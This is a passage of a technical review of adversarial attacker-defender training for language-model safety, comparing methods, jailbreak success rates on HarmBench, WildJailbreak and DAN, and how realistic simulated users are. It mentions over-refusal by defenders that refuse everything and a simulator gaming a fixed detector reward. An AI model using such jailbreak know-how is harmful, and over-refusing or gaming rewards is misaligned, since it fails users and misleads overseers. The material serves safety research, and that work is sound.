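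This argument holds only if refusal scores at least 0 on every prompt. In training, however, Liu and colleagues also penalise refusing harmless requests. Their theory handles this by excluding defenders that refuse such requests, and they say the theorem still holds. But the proof relies on the defender being able to switch to refusing everything, which the exclusion forbids. Repairing the proof requires assuming that some permitted defender can answer harmless requests and still be safe on every prompt, which is much of what the training is supposed to achieve.

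The guarantee is also weaker for a defender that samples its replies, as language models do. The proof then shows only that the average score for each prompt is at least 0. If safe replies score 1, up to half of the replies to a prompt could be unsafe. *MAGIC* solves this problem with a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender's strategy must be optimal for each prompt separately. Every reply it might give must then score at least as well as a refusal. In both theorems, "safe" means safe according to the reward model, so an equilibrium defender could still give harmful replies that the reward model wrongly scores as safe.

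The same proof works for whole conversations if any unsafe reply makes the return −1 and refusing throughout earns at least 0. It fails if the return is the sum of the rewards for each turn. In the doctor's-note conversation, three safe replies worth 1 each and a forgery worth −1 add up to 2, so a non-negative return would not rule out the forgery.

Neither theorem shows that training reaches an equilibrium. Each update improves one model slightly against its current opponent, and the two can cycle. The attacker switches from one tactic to another, the defender learns to resist the new one and partly forgets how to resist the old one, and the attacker switches back. In the idealised game the defender could store a separate answer for every prompt, but in a neural network the same weights produce all the answers. The defender also learns only from prompts the attacker writes, while the theorem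 covers all prompts.

Good results in training are therefore weak evidence that the models are near equilibrium. Liu and colleagues' defender settled at close to 100% harmless replies against its own attacker, but WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded against their trained Qwen2.5-7B 48.9% of the time. Some evidence suggests that circling is avoidable. When Wallace and colleagues paired attackers and defenders from different stages of a training run, later attackers were better at breaking nearly all the defenders, including early ones.

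Paulus and colleagues object to making the game zero-sum, because an attacker that wins whenever the defender loses can win by provoking gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a useful answer. They instead reward the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so it searches for over-refusal as well as unsafe replies. Self-RedTeam also has its attacker rewrite harmless requests, but leaves half of all requests unchanged so that the defender still trains on ordinary wording.

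### How AdvGRPO trains the two models

Bullwinkel and colleagues' method, AdvGRPO, first trains the attacker alone, using single messages against a frozen GPT-4.1. Co-training then pairs this attacker, which has 7 or 14 billion parameters, with an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B as the defender. Training alternates between the two models every ten steps, for up to 500 steps in total. The attacker succeeds often at first, which gives the defender failures to learn from, and then succeeds less often as the defender improves.

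A judge marks the defender's reply to a harmful request from 0 to 10 for how well it matches the harmful goal ($a$), how harmful it is ($c$) and how detailed it is ($d$). The attack score is

$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{a\,(c+d)}{200},$$

and the defender's reward is $1-\mathcal{A}$. For a harmless request, the reward is $a\,d/100$, where $a$ now measures how well the reply matches what the user wanted. A defender that refuses everything gets full marks on the harmful half of its batch and almost nothing on the other half.

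A reply marked 10 for relevance, 0 for harm and 10 for detail has an attack score of 0.5, so an irrelevant refusal would get a higher safety reward. This gives the defender little reason to offer a detailed safe alternative.

AdvGRPO normalises each kind of reward separately within a group before combining them, a technique called GDPO. Suppose four attacks on the same goal have attack scores of 0, 0, 0 and 0.1, and the judge scores their wording 0.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6. Bullwinkel and colleagues weight the attack score by 1 and the wording by 0.5. With those weights, a plain sum gives 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, so the fourth attack, the only one that made any progress, ties with the second, which failed but was better worded. Normalising the scores separately before weighting and adding them gives −1.25, 0.09, −0.80 and 1.96, which puts the fourth attack well ahead of the second.

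This changes much less for the defender. The attempts in each group are either all at a harmful goal or all at a harmless one, so each group has only one kind of reward, and ordinary GRPO would already normalise each kind separately. Any large benefit to the defender probably comes through a better attacker.

The table shows, in percent, attack success rates and the share of harmless XSTest prompts that each defender answered. DAN is a set of jailbreak prompts collected from the internet, and WildGuardTest is a broader set of harmful requests. The AdvGame rows come from Paulus and colleagues' own tests of the same Qwen2.5-7B model.

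| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGRPO, before training | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 | 93.6 |
| AdvGame, before training | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 38.6 | 82.4 |
| AdvGame, after training | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 81.2 |

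AdvGRPO made the defender much safer on every safety test. The improvement was smallest on DAN, whose prompts look least like the attacks used in training. The defender lost little or nothing on XSTest, and its scores on general knowledge and reasoning barely changed. The larger attacker produced the safer defender, although each result comes from a single training run.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compare their results with AdvGame's published scores. AdvGRPO scored 95.6% on XSTest and AdvGame 81.2%, but most of this gap comes from how each team measured, because the untrained model's scores differed by almost as much between the two sets of tests. Relative to their own starting scores, AdvGame lost about one point on XSTest and AdvGRPO lost zero to two. AdvGame reduced attack success by 85% on HarmBench and 72% on DAN, compared with 75% and 39% for AdvGRPO with the larger attacker. AdvGame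 therefore looks stronger on safety, but confirming this would require testing both defenders under the same conditions.

### What the ablations can show

Bullwinkel and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time and trained each version three times for 300 steps. The table gives averages and standard deviations, in percent.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | XSTest answered |
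|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 95.6 ± 1.8 |
| Plain sum of rewards | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 | 96.8 ± 2.1 |
| Switching every step | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 | 96.3 ± 1.0 |
| Attacker not trained first | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 | 96.9 ± 1.0 |

The full method has the lowest average attack success on all three safety tests, but the results overlap heavily. Training the attacker first lowered the WildJailbreak average by about 10 points, with a standard error of about the same size. The effect on HarmBench is clearer, at roughly two standard errors. WildJailbreak results also varied more from run to run without separate normalisation or a trained attacker, which matters to a developer who can do only one run.

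AdvGame's ablations point to a problem with strictly on-policy training. Paulus and colleagues generate attacks and replies with a moving average of each model's recent weights, so the text comes from a slightly different model than the one being trained. When they used the current weights instead, attack success rose from 4.7% to 19.9% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 49.5% on WildJailbreak. They suggest that the current models overfit to each other's latest changes. When two models learn at once, using slightly off-policy data may be worthwhile because it makes training more stable.

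The judge's scoring method also affected the results. AdvGame's judge compares two replies and picks the better one. When it scored each reply separately instead, attack success on HarmBench rose to 14.1%. A version with GRPO and separate scores reached 14.9% and trained unstably. Bullwinkel and colleagues' stable runs show that this instability is not inevitable, and Paulus and colleagues say that better settings or rewards might fix it.

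### Single exchanges or whole conversations

AdvGRPO's main limitation as evidence for this kind of training is that its defenders never trained on conversations. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained some attackers over three turns, and the 14-billion-parameter version succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 90% of AdvBench goals and 91% of HarmBench goals, compared with about 79% on each for the single-message version. But the reported defenders did not train against these stronger attackers.

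Most other co-training methods have the same limitation.

| Method | Who learns | What the defender trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | One model in both roles | One prompt and one reply |
| AdvGame | Two models at once | One prompt and one reply |
| MAGIC | Two models in turn | One prompt and one reply |
| CHASE | Two models in turn | One stored attack and one reply |
| AdvGRPO | Two models in turn | One prompt and one reply |
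| GPT-Red | One attacker and many defenders | Mostly the rest of a task after an inserted attack |

*MAGIC* describes itself as a multi-turn framework, but its only multi-turn part is a test run after training. *CHASE* states that its defender trained on single-turn attacks.

GPT-Red is a partial exception. In the algorithm that Wallace and colleagues describe, the attacker can try many attacks on the defender. The program discards these trials and inserts the finished attack into the defender's task, and the defender continues from that point. The task can involve many steps, but the defender does not usually hold a whole conversation with a hostile user. Some scenarios build up over several turns before the harmful request, but these received less training.

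Training on single exchanges improves safety in multi-turn conversations only modestly. *MAGIC* lowered Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate on WildGuardTest's disguised prompts from 36.5% to 2.3%. But X-Teaming, an automated attack that plans and adapts over several turns, still succeeded in 43.0% of individual attempts, down from 50.7%. At least one of ten strategies worked for 85.4% of harmful goals, down from 94.9%. Liu and colleagues used X-Teaming to test Self-RedTeam on three sizes of Qwen2.5. Attack success fell from 88% to 62% for the smallest model, from 88% to 80% for the middle one and from 76% to 66% for the largest.

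MTSA alternates between training the attacker and the defender on pairs of conversations, and it trains the defender over several turns. *ShallowDefend* (Ma et al.) also trains on multi-turn dialogues, but with scripted users that cannot learn.

Extending AdvGRPO to whole conversations would require a higher turn limit and a simulated user who holds long, harmless conversations. AdvGRPO takes its harmless requests straight from a dataset, so without such a user, the defender could learn to associate long conversations with attacks. The attack score is also a problem because it depends only on the reply to the current message. A harmless question that prepares for a later request will usually get a low score, even if the later request succeeds. AdvGRPO partly makes up for this by also scoring how well the attacker's whole series of messages builds up, but the defender has no equivalent score.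 If the defender's reward for each reply depended on that reply alone, training would not discourage early concessions that make a later harmful reply more likely.

### Attackers that settle on one approach

Attackers tend to converge on a few strategies. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, one tactic eventually made up 86.3% of its attacks. With self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%, and the effective number of tactics was 4.6, compared with 1.9 for the attacker trained against the fixed defender. That attacker also preserved the intent of its assigned goals in only about 60% of its rewrites.

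Co-training does not reliably prevent this convergence. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attackers settled on a narrow set of framings, and suggest that this explains the defender's weak results on DAN. Once one approach works reliably, it dominates each GRPO group, and the reward does not favour a different approach that works equally well.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to restore variety in attackers trained against GPT-4.1. A bonus for less predictable wording reduced the overlap between attacks, but lowered attack success from 83.9% to 73.4%. Most of the new variety was superficial, and a stronger bonus made the attacks incoherent. Another method kept the unpredictability of the wording stable without lowering attack success, but the attacker still relied on the same main strategy. Both methods act on individual words, and the researchers conclude that the reward probably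 has to favour new strategies directly.

Wallace and colleagues instead change the opponents, training GPT-Red against many defenders because, in their early experiments, an attacker that faced only one often settled on a narrow class of attacks. An attacker that faces a single defender gains nothing from testing its opponent before choosing a tactic. But if it faces two defenders with opposite weaknesses, testing can let it beat both, while always using the same tactic beats only one.

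In one experiment, researchers trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and then tried the attacks that worked on one defender against the other eight. Many of these attacks failed, which shows that the attacker had learned to exploit weaknesses specific to individual defenders. The experiment did not measure whether this variety of attacks makes a defender safer.

*CHASE* provides more direct evidence that the choice of attacks matters. Its attacker starts without examples of jailbreaks and has to discover attacks that work. Training a defender on these attacks lowered a score for the quality of harmful answers by 43.2% on average across five other attack methods. When the same training used attacks from PAIR, an existing method that repeatedly revises a prompt, the reduction was 28.6%. The defender trained on PAIR's attacks improved sharply against PAIR but much less against attacks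 that worked differently.

### When one side wins every time

Co-training can also stall because one player becomes too strong. The clearest case is a defender that refuses everything. The rollouts in each group then get equal or nearly equal rewards, so the defender gets little guidance on how to become more helpful. The attacker also learns nothing about how to succeed, because none of its attacks work. Even if the defender answered 1% of harmless requests, only about 8% of groups of eight would contain an answer to reinforce.

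The opposite problem arises when the attacker always wins. *CHASE* trains its defender on about 800 plainly worded harmful requests, which the original model already refuses, and about 800 disguised ones, which it answers. The defender refuses the plain requests in nearly all attempts, so GRPO can only improve the quality of those refusals. With the disguised requests, it complies in nearly all attempts and scores zero. After GRPO, the defender refused 48% of the disguised requests, up from none, but it did so inconsistently.

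*CHASE* therefore adds supervised training. The partly trained defender generates many replies to each disguised request, with sampling set to produce more variety than usual. A judge discards replies that comply and selects the best refusal as the example to imitate, so the defender can learn from refusals it produces only occasionally. If none of the replies is a refusal, another model writes one. The harmless examples in this stage give the defender helpful answers to imitate.

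The resulting defender refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests, but it answered only 44.4% of the harmless XSTest prompts. Its MT-Bench score fell from 7.42 to 5.50. The supervised stage solved the missing-signal problem for refusals but did not teach the defender to recognise harmless requests that look suspicious.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) also trains the attacker and defender together without relying on the defender's own successes. The attacker trains twice in each round, and the defender trains only if at least four successful attacks are available. For each successful attack, the defender learns to prefer a short refusal over the harmful answer. For harmless requests, it learns to prefer an answer from a frozen copy of the defender over a refusal. Even a defender that always refuses would therefore have helpful answers to learn from, if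 the frozen copy still gives them.

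## How closely simulated users resemble real ones

An attacker trained only to beat the defender can drift far from anything a person would write, and even a simulator that stays fixed during training may talk quite unlike a real user. Whether this does harm depends on three things: whether the simulator's messages could pass for a person's, whether simulated users as a group show the same mix of behavior as real ones, and whether a policy trained against the simulator gets better at dealing with people. A simulator can do well on one of these and badly on another. For instance, it might imitate one very patient customer perfectly, but a policy trained with it would never encounter an impatient one.

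### Messages that could pass for a person's

For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 crowd workers solved a mathematics problem or wrote a document with the help of one of nine models. They had GPT-4o play the user on the same tasks. In the tutoring conversations, people wrote an average of 15.5 words per message, while GPT-4o with a plain prompt wrote 87.6. Adding a profile of the person's habits, such as how thoroughly they answer questions, reduced GPT-4o's average to 23.5 words. The profile also made it harder for GPT-4o, acting as a judge, to tell which of two conversations involved the real user.

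The profiles also brought ratings of the assistants closer to people's own ratings. The rank correlation between ratings from simulated and human conversations rose from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing. Part of the remaining gap comes from the model that did the rating. Even when it read the human conversations, its ratings had correlations with people's of only 0.83 and 0.89 in the two tasks.

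However, GPT-4o extracted each profile from the same human conversation that the simulator then had to re-create. A model can evidently act like a particular person if it knows a lot about that person, but this doesn't give a developer thousands of new simulated users to train against. A prompted judge is also a lenient test. Gul and colleagues used three trained detectors instead, and GPT-5.6-Sol got past at least one of them in only 10.2% of its conversations.

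Real users also differ from each other a great deal, so a single simulated user can't reproduce their variation, however realistic it is. In Dou and colleagues' study, 34 pairs of workers happened to tackle the same mathematics problem with the same assistant. In about a third of these pairs, one person reached the right answer and the other didn't.

### Too polite, and sometimes too argumentative

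Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran the most thorough comparison of behaviour. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and shopping tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a language model normally plays that role. They then had 31 simulators play the customer in the same tasks, with the same support agent. The table shows the percentage of customer messages with each feature.

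| Feature of the message | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Very short | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Polite wording | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| Switches to another approach | 8.4 | 19.1 |

Zhou and colleagues score each feature by its overlap with the human rate. If $M$ is the simulator's rate and $H$ the human one, the score is

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H},$$

which gives GPT-4o about 48 for politeness. Their overall index averages such scores with measures of how closely the agent's success rate and the customer's ratings match. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0, while people compared with other people reached 92.7.

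A simulator could score perfectly on a feature and still be unrealistic, because the formula compares averages. If every simulated customer were polite in 15.3% of messages, politeness would score 100, even though some real customers are polite in every message and others in none.

Simulated users tend to volunteer every detail at once and rarely get annoyed, which made the agent's job easier. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. With four models trained specifically to imitate people or users, however, it succeeded less often than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the role, since they also scored lower on the index of resemblance to people. The human results are limited too, because the participants were acting out a written brief and had no flight or refund of their own at stake.

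*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found a similar gap in politeness on the same benchmark, with polite wording in 39.2% of simulated messages and 19.9% of human ones. Message lengths were similar. The paper reports that asking simulators to be less polite narrowed the gap in agent success for some groups of users. Zhou and colleagues tried a broader correction on 50 tasks, using a prompt based on all their findings. It moved some features closer to the human rates, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

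Ordinary chatbot conversations show the same tendency. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared 1,000 real dialogues from 16 domains, such as travel planning and mental health, with seven simulators' attempts at the same tasks. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation, while the prompted simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102, praised the assistant more and gave more personal detail. Giving a simulator a persona suited to the task made it overshare even more. GPT-5.2's distance from real users in the mix of personal details rose from 58.0 to 91.5, where 0 means an identical mix.

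UserLM-8B, the simulator trained to imitate users, came closest to people overall in this comparison but ranked near the bottom in Zhou and colleagues' study. This comparison took some of its test dialogues from WildChat, the public collection of real chatbot conversations on which UserLM-8B was trained. Zhou and colleagues used customer service conversations, which are less like its training data and require the user to follow a detailed brief, which UserLM-8B does poorly.

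How users respond when the assistant refuses a request is the user behaviour that matters most for safety training. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) comes closest to measuring this. It uses WildChat conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and compares the user's next message with a simulator's reply at the same point. The table shows how often real and simulated users pushed back, in percent.

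| User | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5 | 8.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1 | 27.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8 | 25.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0 | 33.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4 | 23.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5 | 7.1 |

Simulated users are not always too agreeable. Four of these five pushed back more often than people did, and GPT-6 Luna did so equally often whether the assistant had disagreed or agreed with it. It reacted instead to whether the assistant was right. After endorsements that a judge considered mistaken, GPT-6 Luna objected 58.1% of the time, compared with 12.2% for real users, and its objections often corrected a belief held by the character it was playing. Showing it real users' reactions to similar replies did not make it more sensitive to disagreement. The exact rates are uncertain because language models supplied all the labels and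 the Claude simulators were run on only 200 conversations.

If simulated users mostly object when the assistant has made a mistake, a policy could learn to back down whenever a user objects, because that is usually the right response in training. It might then also back down when a user objects to a correct refusal, such as a refusal to forge a sick note.

### Training against a simulator and testing with people

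A realistic simulator is useful for training only if the assistant trained with it serves real users better. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by changing the simulator and keeping almost everything else fixed. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant with GRPO in conversations of up to five turns. Two judge models scored each whole conversation on how well the assistant served the user's aim.

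All the simulators started from the same 14-billion-parameter model. Three were prompted to play the user. The first wrote all the user's messages, the second took over after a real user's opening message, and the third also received a persona, such as an impatient user. The fourth was fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat.

Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulator, using the "fresh last reply" regime. The assistant read real stored conversations up to a user's message, wrote one reply, and received a score for that reply alone.

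The first two columns of results below come from WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes the next reply. The first column shows the share of checklist items that the reply satisfied, and the second shows how often it beat the untrained assistant's reply. The last column shows the judges' score, out of 100, in live conversations with a simulator that was not used in training and was fine-tuned on a later collection of human messages.

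| Training | Items satisfied (%) | Wins against untrained (%) | Score with unfamiliar simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | n/a | 61.1 |
| Role-play throughout | 53.6 | 55.4 | 73.0 |
| Role-play after a real opening | 56.6 | 59.9 | 74.7 |
| Role-play with personas | 57.7 | 61.3 | 76.8 |
| Stored histories, single replies | 61.0 | 67.9 | 80.9 |
| Simulator fine-tuned on human messages | 61.5 | 68.4 | 82.8 |

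Live multi-turn training did not by itself beat training on stored histories. On WildBench, the assistant trained on stored histories won 57% to 63% of its comparisons with the three assistants trained on role-players. It tied with the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator, winning 49.3% of those comparisons. In live tests with five different simulators, the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator beat the stored-history assistant with all five, by 0.9 to 2.2 points. The best assistant trained on a role-player beat the stored-history assistant by a point or less when tested with two of the role-players, but trailed it by 4.1 points with the unfamiliar simulator.

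WildBench favours the stored-history method because it tests the same task that method trains on, writing one reply to a given history. The two approaches differ in who wrote the history and also in whether they reward a single reply or a whole conversation, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

In the test with people, 283 participants worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement for at least five turns. At each turn they saw replies from two assistants side by side, chose one and continued from it. They chose the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator over the untrained assistant 58.1% of the time, and over the assistant trained on the simplest role-player 57.3% of the time. They chose the assistant trained on the role-player over the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no detectable improvement.

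That last figure contrasts sharply with the training results, in which the same assistant's score with its own role-player rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. A developer who looked only at those conversations would have reported a large success.

The human study left out the assistant trained on stored histories and the two better role-players, so only automatic tests compare live training with stored training. Each conversation also continued from the preferred reply, so each assistant responded to a history that the other had partly written. This may have hidden differences in how they steer a conversation.

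Two further results suggest that human data matters more than the simulator's general ability. Replacing the role-player with a newer model of up to 32 billion parameters produced no significant gain, while enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the share of satisfied items from 61.5% to 64.8%. Suh and colleagues also compared nine measures of human likeness with the quality of the resulting assistants. Measures of meaning, message length and when to stop roughly tracked assistant quality, but average word length and capitalisation did not.

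### Sounding natural and staying on task

Fine-tuning on human messages makes a simulator more likely to drift from its assigned goal. Training conversations need a user who pursues that goal, but the surest way to convey it is to recite it, which real people seldom do. Gul and colleagues built UserLM-2.0 to reduce this conflict between pursuing the goal and sounding like a real person. They started with a model fine-tuned on WildChat users, then used reinforcement learning to reward it both for conveying the task and for being classified as real by a detector that separates real users from simulated ones.

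A conversation counts as valid if it is free of basic malfunctions, ends properly, conveys at least 80% of the task, and gets past at least one of three detectors. The table shows, in percent, how the choice of naturalness reward affected the results.

| Naturalness reward | Fooled a detector | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 68.2 | 27.8 |
| None, task rewards only | 42.0 | 20.7 |
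| Rating by a prompted judge | 14.0 | 10.5 |
| Fixed detector | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| Detector retrained every 25 steps | 71.8 | 46.2 |
| Real users | 100.0 | 80.2 |

Training a simulator with a badly chosen reward was worse than using no reward. In early experiments, a simulator trained against a fixed detector earned the maximum naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing longer messages in fewer turns. Retraining the detector on the simulator's latest output at least partly prevented this.

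A detector that specialises in UserLM-2.0 can still recognise it easily. It gave the simulator's conversations an average probability of 9.4% of being real, compared with about 96% for real conversations. The simulator's average was 25.3% before reinforcement learning, so on this test, the strictest one, it became less natural as it got better at staying on task. It also still struggles with long briefs. When it had one piece of information to convey, 91% of its conversations were valid, but with seven only 13% were.

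Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned model, the strongest previously released simulator, was valid in only 14.1% of conversations, yet people preferred the assistant trained with it. A simulator can evidently fail most of Gul and colleagues' checks and still be useful for training, at least for open-ended help. Gul and colleagues evaluated UserLM-2.0 but not an assistant trained with it, so whether it would produce a better assistant is an open question.

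*MIMESIS* aims to model why users write what they write. Its simulator learns first from human conversations, then from a dataset in which people reported their reasons for each message and their reactions to each reply. It then practises 13 patterns found in that data through reinforcement learning, such as judging the answer by an unstated criterion or declining to clarify. On one measure of fidelity to human conversations, the 9-billion-parameter version scored 94.0, against 80.6 for Claude Opus 5, the best of the comparison models.

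Agents trained with this simulator also did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. Their average score over eight environments was 29.5, compared with 26.1, and they scored higher with each of nine simulators that neither group had trained with. No people took part in that test. Agreement among nine simulators is encouraging but, given Suh and colleagues' results, doesn't replace a human study.

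*MIMESIS* also reports that leading models make τ-bench far too easy when they play the customer, with agents succeeding 82% to 84% of the time, compared with 63.6% when people play the customer. However, Zhou and colleagues obtained the same 63.6% with GPT-5.2 as the agent, whereas *MIMESIS* names GPT-5.5. If the human figure was carried over from the older agent, part of the gap comes from a better agent rather than easier users.

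### What changes when the user may mean harm

Suh and colleagues measured collaboration with small assistants, and no users in their study sought anything harmful. Their warning about testing a model against the simulator it trained with probably still applies to safety, since a rising safety score against the training attacker would look just as convincing. Errors in the simulated user's behaviour can also compound over a conversation, as in Wang and colleagues' bound on the mismatch between real and simulated users. Stored histories performed well, which is a reason to include them as a baseline in safety experiments too.

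The advantage of human data is less certain to carry over to safety training. Gul and colleagues trained on WildChat with the toxic conversations removed, and Liu and colleagues took their real dialogues from the same filtered set. A simulator trained on such data may imitate an ordinary customer well but still be poor at imitating someone who pursues a harmful aim.

Safety training can also go wrong when simulated users are too mild to bring out the policy's failures. If a policy has a 5% chance of giving in at each turn and the attacker leaves after one refusal, about 66% of groups of eight conversations contain no failure. These groups give GRPO no training signal because all their outcomes are identical. If the attacker keeps going for ten turns, only about 2% of groups have identical outcomes.

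Simulated users can also be unrealistically careful. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) finds that simulated people often apply security rules too strictly or behave in an idealised way. Real people tend to disclose more when they have explicit control over their data, but some simulators disclosed less in the same situation. Training with such users gives a policy few chances to learn how to protect careless people.

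If simulated users are difficult only when they mean harm, the policy can make the other error and distrust harmless users who insist. Suppose half the training conversations have a harmful aim, and that after a refusal 90% of the harmful users insist but only 2% of the harmless ones do. Then 98% of insistent users mean harm, so the policy can score well by treating insistence as proof of harmful intent. In real use, perhaps 10% of the people who get a refusal have a harmful aim. If 90% of them insist and so do 20% of everyone else (close to the rate of pushback Huang measured), only a third of insistent users mean harm, and the policy would wrongly suspect the other two thirds.

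Making the harmless simulated users insist 20% of the time lowers the 98% to 82%. The rest of the difference comes from the training mix, which contains far more harmful users than real traffic does. A developer may want that mix to include enough attacks, so the rewards for helping insistent but harmless users have to be strong enough to offset it.

Vulnerable users are especially hard to simulate realistically. *SimAI* (2026) simulates people whose delusions or emotional dependence may deepen over a long conversation, so that developers don't need a psychologist to act out every case, but it leaves open whether the findings hold for real users. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental-health chatbots, raises the more basic problem that nobody has settled what a realistic conversation of this kind looks like. Clinicians know therapy transcripts best, but people are usually much more direct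 with a chatbot than in therapy.

### How people persist

The best-known record of determined human attackers, MHJ (Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks), predates most of this work. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced red-teamers to pursue 240 harmful goals against four defended versions of Llama-3-8B. Each person had up to 30 minutes per goal, and if the first attempt succeeded only partly, a second person started from scratch. Successful attempts took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence, and about 92% needed more than one message. MHJ contains 2,912 messages in 537 successful conversations from this experiment and a related one on biosecurity.

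On the three defences where a direct comparison was possible, the human red-teamers' success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. Li and colleagues urge caution about this gap, because the automated attacks used a single message and the red-teamers had several turns. One defence also resisted automated attacks better than another but failed more often against people. This change in ranking is more telling than the gap, because it means that a defence that looks strongest against simulated attackers may not be strongest against human ones.

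A persistent person can change their approach as well as keep going for more turns. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares the instructions that human and automated red-teamers receive. People get the context and work out a strategy themselves, switching between attacking and judging how the attack is going. Automated attackers need their methods spelled out, and a separate model usually does the judging. A person who notices that an approach isn't working can switch to an unrelated one, whereas a simulator told to insist will probably keep insisting until it reaches the turn limit.

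Many ordinary people leave when the assistant disagrees with them, while Huang's simulators rarely used the option not to reply. A realistic population would therefore include many users who give up sooner than a simulator does and a few who persist for much longer and with more imagination.

MHJ can't be used to estimate those proportions. It contains only successful attacks, and most of the attackers had tested at least three leading models before release, so it is weak evidence of how an average person with a harmful aim behaves. Replaying its conversations against a new model also removes the adaptation that made them work, although the defenders trained by Ma and colleagues were still much worse at resisting them than at resisting automated attacks.

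### Whether an attacker has to be realistic

One could argue that a simulated attacker doesn't need to resemble a real user if its purpose is to find the worst case. Anyone can paste in a strange, long-winded message that gets a harmful answer, and people who want to misuse a model can have another model write their messages. On this view, a red-team model should look for whatever works, and requiring it to sound like a person only narrows the search.

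That argument is good for finding failures but weaker for training on them, because a machine-written style can become a cue for refusal. Gul and colleagues' detectors, with 395 million parameters, can tell simulated users from real ones quite reliably, and a policy many times that size could presumably do the same. If a trained attacker writes the harmful conversations and the harmless ones come from a dataset of human messages, the policy could do well in training but fail to refuse a harmful request that a person types in two careless lines. Using the same simulator to write both kinds of conversation makes style a weaker cue, even if neither kind sounds quite human.

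An attacker that earns its reward through odd phrasing may also use up limited training time on weaknesses that few people would ever encounter. This is one reason to filter out implausible conversations, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red's conversations. But the filter may remove a strange attack that works and that somebody will eventually find.

Typos and short messages are probably the least important part of realism for simulated attackers. It matters more that the attackers cover the approaches real ones take and change course when one fails. Simulated harmless users need to resemble real people more closely, because the policy can learn only from them that an impatient or evasive person usually has an ordinary reason for asking.

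## What live conversations cost compared with stored ones

A simulated user must run for every live training conversation, while a developer can build stored transcripts once and reuse them for many training runs. The extra compute for live conversations depends on their length, the sizes of the models and how many of the policy's replies the trainer uses.

### Counting the tokens

Suppose a trainer generates eight conversations from one seed. Each has six exchanges, with 60 tokens in every user message and 300 in every reply. It would take less compute for the policy to write eight replies to one stored history that ends with the sixth user message.

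| Cost | Eight replies to a stored history | Eight live conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the policy writes | 2,400 | 14,400 |
| Tokens the simulator writes | 0 | 2,400 |
| Tokens the simulator reads, without a cache | 0 | 43,200 |
| Tokens the simulator reads, with a cache | 0 | at most 14,400 |
| Tokens the judge reads for one verdict per conversation | 17,280 | 17,280 |
| Tokens in the training pass | 17,280 | 17,280 |
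| Generation steps in sequence | 1 | 11 |

The seed supplies the opening message, so the simulator writes five messages per conversation. It needs the conversation so far each time, which is 360 tokens at its first call and 1,800 at its fifth. A cache stores the computation for earlier text, so the simulator processes only what is new. For $K$ conversations of $T$ exchanges, with $a$ tokens per reply and $u$ per user message, the simulator reads

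$$K(a+u)\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

tokens without a cache and at most $K(a+u)(T-1)$ with one. Going from six exchanges to twelve multiplies the first figure by 4.4 and the second by 2.2. *UserArena* (2026), a benchmark of simulated shoppers, measured this growth directly. Among simulators that operate a shop's graphical interface and carry their history along, token costs rose as the history got longer.

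A judge that scores every reply has the same problem. Without a cache, it would read 60,480 tokens in this example, 3.5 times as many as if it scored only the finished conversation.

The policy and the simulator also have to wait for each other. A live conversation takes six replies and five user messages, or 2,100 tokens generated in sequence, compared with 300 for a reply to a stored history. A trainer can keep the hardware busy by running many conversations at once, but a synchronous update still has to wait for the slowest one.

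### What the trainer gets for the tokens

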